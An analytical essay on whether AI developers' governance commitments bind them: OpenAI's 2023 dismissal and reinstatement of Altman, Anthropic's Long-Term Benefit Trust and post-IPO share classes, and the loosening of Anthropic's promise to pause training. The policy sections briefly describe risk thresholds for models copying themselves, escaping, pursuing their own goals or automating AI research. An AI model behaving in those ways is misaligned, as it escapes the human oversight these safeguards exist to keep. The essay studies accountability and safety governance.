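The board's right to remove a chief executive for the sake of the mission was a constraint on OpenAI, and keeping it meant letting Altman's dismissal stand. The employees' share sale gives a rough idea of what that would have cost, since it closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. If OpenAI had been worth nothing without Altman, the cost would have been $80 billion. The actual cost would have been lower because some staff, models and contracts would have survived. If half the value had survived, it would have been $40 billion. The board could expect almost no gain in reputation to offset this loss, because the publicity was so hostile.

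Nadella testified that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking on Altman's team at nearly $25 billion. Spread over all 770 OpenAI employees, that is about $32 million each.

Only about 2% of this money, or $1.6 billion at the February price, belonged to the nonprofit, although it would also have lost its claim to any profits above the caps. Employees and investors would have borne most of the rest of the loss, so the three outside directors were risking other people's money.

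The directors also did not know how much the dismissal could cost when they acted. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports WilmerHale's conclusion that they had not realized it would destabilize the company. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. If the directors thought on Thursday that there was a 5% chance of losing the whole $80 billion, the expected cost was $4 billion. If the letter raised the chance to 90%, the expected cost by Monday was $72 billion. These probabilities are only illustrative, but the directors accepted something like the lower cost and refused the higher one, so the dismissal is weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice than the $80 billion figure suggests.

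The board defended the dismissal on Sunday, when the danger to OpenAI was already obvious, and discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Toner called this an option worth considering, but Sutskever recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also testified that when executives warned of OpenAI's destruction, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Her reply was close to the Charter's promise to step aside for another project, though many employees must have found it outrageous.

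In the end the loss was small, at least for shareholders. The sale went through about three months later at nearly three times the previous year's valuation.

### Was the constraint real?

The directors' use of their power to dismiss Altman is evidence that the constraint was real. They removed a prominent chief executive while the company was thriving, without consulting an investor that had put in billions. At an ordinary start-up, investors would probably have had board seats and blocked the removal. Altman was reinstated only after days of negotiation, in which the directors won a few concessions, including an outside investigation and his absence from the board for several months.

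The board's power to dismiss the chief executive failed as a constraint the first time the board used it, and the failure changed who held that power. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had disbanded both her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Fried and Reiter argue that the board endangered investors and may also have made OpenAI less safe, since safety-minded researchers, including in their view Murati and Sutskever, later left to start competing companies. But those researchers left after Altman was reinstated, so their departures may show the damage from a failed dismissal and be little evidence of what a successful one would have done.

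If the board had interviewed Altman, written down its evidence and secured Murati's public support, it would at least have kept Shear on its side, and perhaps some of the staff. Waiting until the share sale had closed would also have been wise. But OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft's servers, and its employees would still have had an interest in a higher share price. The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but that power was not enough to resolve the crisis the dismissal caused.

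### What the episode shows about the founders

The decision to dismiss Altman is evidence about the four board members who made it, three of whom were neither founders nor managers. It cannot show that Altman or Brockman sincerely wanted a board that could restrain them. The founders deserve some credit for seating outsiders with enough votes to restrain them, because a founder who cared only about appearances would have been more careful to fill the board with friends.

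Sutskever is the exception, a founder who voted to enforce the constraint while he owned a valuable stake. By the time of the trial he valued that stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). But he did not expect the dismissal to threaten the company, and he changed sides when it did. He explained at the trial that the mission "is larger than the structure." That may be sincere, but the same principle would excuse abandoning any structure once keeping it required a sacrifice.

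The evidence is less favorable to Altman. If the directors' testimony is accurate, he benefited from being seen as a supervised chief executive while withholding the information the board needed to supervise him, as a signaler would. He denies this. His terms for returning, which are undisputed, removed most of the people who had tried to enforce the constraint. He may have sincerely believed that they were incompetent and about to destroy OpenAI, and many of his employees would have agreed after that weekend.

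### Results of the four tests

OpenAI fails the cost test here. Letting the dismissal stand would plainly have harmed the company more than any gain in reputation could offset, and it reinstated Altman. The directors resisted for a few days, which is evidence of their own sincerity but not of management's.

On the loosening test, the wording of the constraint stayed the same, but the people enforcing it were replaced in the same week that it first bound Altman. The model predicts this timing for signaling. Drift could also explain the replacement, since employees who joined for the mission had come to own shares worth far more than anyone expected in 2019.

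The amendment test gives different results for OpenAI's formal rules and for what happened in practice. Only directors could change the board, and most of them had no stake in the company. But Altman and Microsoft, who both stood to gain, helped choose the new members. The legal barrier to repeal, *k*, looked very high, but a job offer from Microsoft was enough to get around it.

OpenAI had said publicly that its nonprofit controlled the business, and the dismissal showed that this was legally accurate. The claim left out how much that control depended on the consent of employees and Microsoft, although OpenAI's leaders may not have known this themselves before November 2023. The directors' own public account of the dismissal was more misleading. They said it followed a "deliberative review process," but WilmerHale found that there had been no full inquiry.

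## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, in 2021. It had already chosen a different governance structure from OpenAI's when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. An ordinary board oversees the company, and a separate five-person body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects some of the directors and eventually most of them. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

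Anthropic said in 2023 that public benefit status was not enough because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors still have an incentive to favor profit. It therefore created the Trust, a stockholder that does not profit. An early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's 2021 funding documents, and the company spent the next two years asking lawyers to look for flaws in the plan.

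### How the trust works

The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, that only the trust holds. The stock now carries no claim on profits and no vote on general stockholder matters, but it lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how this power would grow. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones.

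Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Originally, they had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees. Under the 2026 prospectus, they give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

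Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, which is the first to hear about new trustees. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, which would exclude a manager, but it exempts "controlled companies." KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

Anthropic must notify the trustees before taking certain major steps. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). An earlier charter required five calendar days' notice for transfers of stock carrying half or more of the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. That leaves part-time trustees very little time to find and seat new directors. The trustees can also ask for any information they reasonably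 need, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

The trustees cannot set safety policy or dismiss the chief executive themselves. They have to persuade the directors to act, or replace those directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report published in German by Bilanz, also describes a power to block important decisions, but the 2023 accounts mention only a right to advance notice of them. Anthropic expected any intervention by the trust to concern extreme events, such as a temptation to release a dangerous model to be first to market, rather than ordinary commercial strategy.

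Under the trust agreement, Anthropic can enforce the trustees' duties, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither has much reason to object when the trustees are too lenient, and no outsider has the role that the attorneys general had at OpenAI.

### The seats the trust filled and left empty

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, so Anthropic met that deadline. However, one of the four seats requires an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

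The trust has chosen four directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Jay Kreps, a software executive who resigned in May 2026. Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7, according to loops, so all four can have served together for about three months at most.

The vacancy mattered because it left the trust with only three of the six sitting directors. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months the trust had a legal right to a majority, but management could have won any vote that split the board along those lines. The trustees may have needed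 time to find someone suited to a company about to go public. But they could have restored their majority by filling one seat, which suggests they did not expect a dispute with management.

The trust's membership also changed. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. By late October only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained from the original five. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One position was vacant.

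In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair. A former central banker may be harder to intimidate than a researcher who depends on the industry for work, but may be less able to tell when a model is dangerous.

### Three ways to amend the trust

Anthropic wanted the trust to be difficult to undo, but doubted that it had got the design right on the first try. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes:

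1. The trustees and the stockholders agree.
2. The trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders agrees, with or without the trustees.

The second route had to expire, because the trustees could otherwise have rewritten their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen. The third, which Anthropic called a "failsafe," is the most important for the amendment test because it lets people with a financial interest in Anthropic overrule people without one. The required supermajority grows with the trust's power, on the theory that Anthropic will have less need to experiment later and the stakes will be higher. This is a sensible response to what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, since the rewards for abolishing the trust will also grow.

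Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large the supermajority was. To find out, Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, obtained Anthropic's certificates of incorporation from the State of Delaware (Willison, 2026). AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* lists the thresholds. One route required 85% of the general votes, excluding the trust's own. The other required separate approvals by different classes of stock, including 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Changing the certificate to modify the trust also required approval from 75% of the board.

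These are high barriers. Under the 85% rule, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could block a change. On a five-member board, the 75% rule requires four directors, so once the trust had elected three, at least two of those three would have had to agree.

Yet the certificate did not match Anthropic's description of a failsafe, because stockholders could not convert the trust's stock into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic's description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to this rule, but that it might refer to the separate trust agreement. In October 2026, loops found no stockholder override in the latest certificate either, and concluded that the mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

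The trust agreement could undo the protection in the certificate. Even if nobody can convert the Class T stock without the trust's consent, stockholders who can rewrite the agreement that determines who gives that consent could replace the trustees with people who will agree. Someone who read only the certificate would then overestimate how hard the trust is to abolish.

### The share classes of the public offering

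Anthropic went public in November 2026. The company and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in an offering that closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). Press estimates put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
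| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders, including the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
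| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The founders had not held extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Their new share alone decides general votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three of its founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace every director at once.

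These votes gave the founders more power and investors less. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for its later investors to elect, so that their views would be represented "into the future." After the offering, the founders' share controls the election of every director except the trust's four. Anthropic warns Class A holders in the prospectus that they generally cannot affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote."

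### Who could abolish the trust now

Under Delaware's general rules, a company changes its charter when the board proposes an amendment and a majority of the votes approve it. A class of stock also votes separately on an amendment that would damage its special rights. To abolish the Class T share, Anthropic would therefore need approval from the board, a majority of which the trust can elect, from the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes, and from the trust itself. If the trustees agreed, as few as four founders might also have to agree. Public stockholders could not force or prevent the change.

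It is harder to tell whether anyone can abolish the trust against the trustees' wishes. After a detailed reading of the registration statement, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The certificate in force before the offering contained no such override, but *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the October filing also made public the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders. The new employee stock is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading because it pays nothing and carries votes on only a few matters, which may well include the future of the trust. Still, a commentator's summary is weaker evidence than the clause itself, and the trust's safety depends considerably on the size of the employee majority required.

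If Mowshowitz is right, four founders and enough of the staff could vote to abolish the trust without the consent of the trustees, public investors, Amazon or Google. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, had to threaten to leave to defeat their board.

A high threshold might not help much in that kind of crisis. About 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter supporting Altman, which would easily satisfy an 85% rule. If Anthropic's trust used its directors to dismiss a popular chief executive, it might face a similar majority within days.

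There is a reasonable case for such an override. Employees can already destroy a company's value by leaving, so the override may only formalize that power. Requiring two groups to agree is also safer than letting either one act alone, and many of Anthropic's staff joined because they cared about safety. Employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, which makes it harder for a rival to buy influence over the trust. But voting is much easier than resigning en masse, so in the model's terms the override lowers the cost of repeal, *k*, in the situation where the trust would matter most.

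The founders' new share probably also closed the route that investors had in 2023. Class A holders have only 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot reach a majority, let alone a supermajority, without the founders. If the old 85% threshold applied to today's votes, the founders would need 34.9 points on top of their 50.1, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Those votes could come from friendly investors, employees and the founders' own Class A shares.

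Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock disappears. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose." That would leave Anthropic as an ordinary public benefit corporation, a form it described as insufficient in 2023.

### Whom the structure protects the mission from

The structure protects the mission very well from impatient stockholders. A hedge fund could buy every Class A share on the market and still be outvoted. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, but their Class N shares carry no general voting rights.

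The trust does much less to limit the influence of suppliers, and Microsoft affected the outcome at OpenAI without a board seat. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes in place of rent for chips. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports. Zinner rightly cautions that these contracts do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But if Anthropic slowed down for safety, it would still have to pay for its chips, and neither the trust nor the founders could cancel that obligation by a vote.

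Only the trust protects the mission from the founders, and that protection is weaker if they can overrule the trust with their employees' help. A founder committed to self-binding might have given a veto to someone outside the company.

Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which reduces their financial interest in abandoning the mission. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. If a reckless product launch raised the share price by 10%, a founder who kept everything would gain about $2 billion. A founder who gave away 80% would gain about $400 million, which is still a very large sum.

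The pledge gives the founders another reason to want a high share price, because a higher price means more money for the causes they support. Someone who hopes to pay for malaria treatment with Anthropic stock may find it easier to excuse a profitable risk than someone who wants the money for themselves. The founders give up nothing until they transfer the shares, so the pledge will be stronger evidence of sincerity once they have done so.

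The founders can give away their shares without giving up control, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote however little stock they own. Dario Amodei also holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into a Public Benefit Fund, where they carry no vote. These shares were about 5% of the company at the time of the filing and were worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

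### Critics who find the trust too weak and too strong

In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman mainly argues that the trust may be unable to do anything stockholders dislike, because they could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic had not published the details that would settle the matter. Anthropic sometimes emphasized that the trust was an experiment, Stein-Perlman adds, but mostly cited it as a reason to believe the company would put safety and shared benefits ahead of profit.

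Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite problem, a trust strong enough to override investors. According to the abstract on LexBlog, they argue that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's caused "double trouble" by harming investors and setting back their own mission. A trustee could do the same by forcing Anthropic to slow down while a less careful competitor took its customers and its influence over the technology.

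In reply to both complaints, the designers describe the trust as a "modest experiment" and the failsafe as protection for stockholders in case the trustees behave badly. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 announcement that it was not yet ready to offer the trust as an example for others. Nobody had tried a purpose trust of this kind at a company of this importance, so making the first version permanent would have been reckless. The designers' reply makes a convincing case for some failsafe.

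The argument is less convincing about who should control the failsafe. Giving investors control made sense as a way to protect them. If founders and employees now control it, the failsafe mainly protects management from the trustees, and the investors Fried and Reiter discuss have lost the remedy they had in 2023. Allowing only people with no stake in Anthropic to overrule the trustees would have been just as flexible. For example, a panel of retired judges could decide whether the trustees had abused their position.

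### What Anthropic disclosed and when

Anthropic's first detailed description of the trust, in 2023, disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trustees. This is the most damaging fact about the trust, and Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering it. But readers did not know how large a majority was needed, and for three years Anthropic cited the trust as a safeguard without publishing the trust agreement.

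By Li's reasoning about hidden commitments, Anthropic's silence about the threshold was a reason to suspect that it was low. The silence may have had an innocent explanation, since private companies rarely publish such agreements and investors may have wanted the terms kept private, but publishing a single percentage would have been very little burden for Anthropic.

Anthropic filed the trust agreement as one of 33 exhibits on October 26, 2026, when it needed to sell shares to the public. Four days earlier, Bilanz was still describing the trust's rules as undisclosed. In the filing, Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise," although none of the four trustees then serving was known mainly for work on AI safety, the first field listed.

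### Has the trust ever overruled management?

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who at the company "actually gets to say no." The trust has the clearest legal claim to that role, but there is no public record of it removing a director or forcing management to reverse a decision. There is also no known dispute with the trustees over Anthropic's loosening of its promise to pause training or its refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

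A record without visible conflict could mean that the trust works. Managers who know that the trustees can replace most of the board may drop a bad plan before anyone objects, and Anthropic expected the trust to act only in extreme situations. It could also mean that the trustees defer to management. Zachary Robinson, one of the original five trustees, praised the leadership's lasting commitment to safety in a statement Anthropic published when he left. Departing trustees seldom use a company's announcement to criticize it, so his praise is weak evidence for either explanation. Minutes showing that trustees had objected to a plan and won would be far better evidence.

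### Results of the four tests

The cost test has no result, because nothing public shows the trust making Anthropic give up a sale, delay a model or accept worse terms from investors. Anthropic's offering price of $83 was above the range of $70 to $78 it first proposed (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*), so investors either expected the trust to cost them little or valued the reputation that came with it. The founders' pledges limit what they keep and could become a real sacrifice, but they don't restrict what Anthropic may do.

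The trust has done better than OpenAI's profit cap on the loosening test. Its right to elect directors grew as promised, and Anthropic did not remove that right before the offering, when investors might have welcomed the change. But the trust has not yet visibly constrained Anthropic, so it has not faced the pressure that led OpenAI to loosen its constraints. If the offering gave founders and employees a new way to overrule the trustees, Anthropic loosened the trust before it was tested.

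The trust does worst on the amendment test. In 2023 a supermajority of investors, who stood to profit, could change the trust without its consent. By Mowshowitz's account, founders and employees, who also own stock, can now do so if both groups agree. That requirement makes a hasty repeal less likely, and the pledges weaken the founders' motive. However, nobody outside Anthropic has a veto, whereas OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general.

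The marketing test gives mixed results. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and disclosed the failsafe from the beginning, as a company sincerely binding itself would. But it also relied on the trust's reputation for three years before outsiders could read the trust agreement.

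## Anthropic's promise to pause training

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. The policy was a voluntary document, the weakest legal form available to an AI developer. Anthropic's board had revised it eight times by July 2026, and the fourth revision removed the promise to pause.

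### What the 2023 policy required

Anthropic sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

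Each level required safeguards against theft and escape before Anthropic trained a model further, and safeguards against misuse before it released the model. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a model but did not yet have the required safeguards for it.

The policy also specified how a pause would start. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic aimed to have the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should trigger at 100. A model that doesn't trigger them at 99 units would be tested again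 by 396, still well below 600.

If the tests triggered and the next safety level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would activate those safeguards and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the tests had been too cautious. If so, it could write better tests, update the policy and resume. Otherwise the pause would last until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put that level's protections against theft and escape in place. If a model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and executives would consider deleting them.

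The promise is unusually precise for a voluntary commitment. But Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them, and decided whether an alarm was false. The board could change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as Anthropic published the change before it took effect. Nobody outside the company had to agree, so the cost of repeal, *k*, was very low.

The 2023 text made one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify. A footnote on how to set the levels added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

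### Nine versions in under three years

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers every revision up to version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, 2026. The table rates each change by what the text requires Anthropic to do, which sometimes differs from Anthropic's own description of the change.

| Version | Main changes | Direction | What was approaching |
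|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | Promise to pause | First version | ASL-3 models, which Anthropic thought possible within a year or two |
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Testing every six months instead of three; no fixed safety buffer; wider exception for rivals' conduct; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly looser | Preparation of ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | New weapons threshold; end of the promise to define each level's tests in advance | Mixed | ASL-3 safeguards, activated in May |
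| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | ASL-3 safeguards, activated the same month |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | End of the promise to pause; regular Risk Reports and public safety goals | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure | A research threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to rule out |
| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | Narrower reading of the AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Slightly looser | The next Risk Report |
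| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | The next Risk Report |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Neutral | The next Risk Report |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed again; fewer staff entitled to unredacted reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mostly looser | The August Risk Report, which covers the model Mythos 5 |

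Anthropic loosened some of the policy's requirements early on, after failing to meet them. In a review of the policy's first year, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had finished the latest tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Version 2.0 then doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic argued that the three-month schedule had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict a buffer precisely. Both arguments are plausible, and Anthropic volunteered the failures. The same revision also added a threshold and new internal reports, as a company repairing a faulty rule might do, but it changed both of the missed requirements to match what Anthropic was already doing.

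The changes in spring 2025 came just before a deadline. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. Version 2.1 dropped that promise less than two months before Anthropic activated its first ASL-3 safeguards, although it did describe some of the abilities that would require stronger ones. Version 2.2 then narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from many people misusing a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. That may be right, but a company about to miss the standard would have made the same change in the same month. Only dated internal records could show whether engineers had objected to the rule earlier.

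Anthropic deserves credit for keeping a public changelog. By May 2026 it had also published redlines, which mark every changed word, for version 2.2 and for each revision after 3.0. It listed none for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0. A redline of 3.0 would be hard to read because that version was a complete rewrite, but Anthropic described 2.1 as a minor update, so a redline of it should be easy to follow.

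### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally," meaning the industry recommendations. Its main promises are these:

| Promise | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3 | Always |
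| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Always |
| Publish safety goals and grade its own progress | Always, but the goals are not binding |
| Get an outside review of a Risk Report | When the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version |
| Delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Only while Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and a clear lead |
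| Delay development until its safeguards match those of its competitors | Only if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety |
| Try to match a rival's better safeguard | Only if it would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival, and without a promise to delay |

Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

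Anthropic therefore promises to delay if it is well ahead or if all its serious rivals are careful. It makes no such promise for a close race with even one careless rival. Anthropic considered that situation likely enough to rewrite the policy for it, and the temptation to skip safeguards would also be greatest then.

Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause at other times, and the current text says that it "would strongly consider pausing." A company that says it might pause has not limited itself, since it was already free to do so. Another new rule constrains Anthropic more, because it requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing out that its rivals' models are dangerous too. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

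### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that risk depends on the whole industry. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also says that governments had moved slowly and that its thresholds were much harder to measure than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

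Some later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The announcement cites RAND, a research institute, which judged that meeting its highest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The argument about competition is serious, but Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it wrote in its footnote that their conduct was no excuse. The change since then was that other companies and governments had followed Anthropic's example less than it had hoped. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and California and New York passed laws requiring developers to publish such frameworks, but the federal government did not act. A sincere company could reasonably reconsider its promise after that.

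The difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason to stop promising a pause. Anthropic could have treated an unclear result as a crossed threshold, as it says it did when it activated ASL-3 safeguards. An unclear result is a reason to change the test or the margin of safety, but is not by itself a reason to continue training.

### Whether the promise had begun to bind

Critics can point to the timing of the change. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

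Anthropic then narrowed the higher threshold twice. Version 3.1 specified that AI would have to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips and experiments, so the new reading is harder to satisfy. Version 3.4 added that the threshold remains uncrossed if progress is merely steady, even when it would have slowed dramatically without AI. If progress would otherwise have fallen to half its old pace, for example, AI tools could double it without crossing the threshold. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement rather than steady progress. This reason is coherent, but both changes also made the company less likely to have to declare the threshold crossed.

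Anthropic does not dispute that it acted early. It wrote in its announcement that it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels," and it acknowledges in the policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen." Loosening a constraint just before it becomes hard to keep to is consistent with signaling.

Crossing AI R&D-4 would not automatically have stopped training. It would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own, and the company had already begun publishing reports on that subject for its new models. The expensive requirements, including security against state-backed thieves, came later. The critics' strongest argument is therefore that Anthropic foresaw those requirements and removed the promise before it had to meet them.

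Anthropic activated part of the policy in November 2026, around the time of its public offering, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Under the 2023 text, Anthropic would have had to stop training if it crossed a threshold without the safeguards ready. Crossing a threshold now has that effect only if Anthropic is well ahead or all its serious rivals are careful.

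Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast." In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He is right about revision, since Anthropic's board could change the policy by a vote. That made the policy less binding than the arrangement in Homer, where Ulysses tells his crew to tie him tighter if he begs for release. But the warning he describes fits version 2.0 much better than the 2023 original, which mentioned only an extreme emergency.

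### GovAI's analysis

Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance organization GovAI, began with a negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they worry that without the promise Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. They were less concerned because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and because they believed the promise had always been conditional. For example, version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards had reached a threshold or was about to.

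Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. Keeping the promise would have meant falling behind its competitors. Keeping it but using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the company's risks. They also report an argument that the old rule discouraged honesty, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

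Their comparison omits a fourth option, in which an outside body decides whether rivals' conduct justifies an exception. Under that arrangement, Anthropic would not have had to stop alone forever, but it could not have excused itself either. Williams and Freund do suggest other promises Anthropic could have made alone with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Anthropic did not add them, which is some evidence against the view that it gave up only what competition made impossible.

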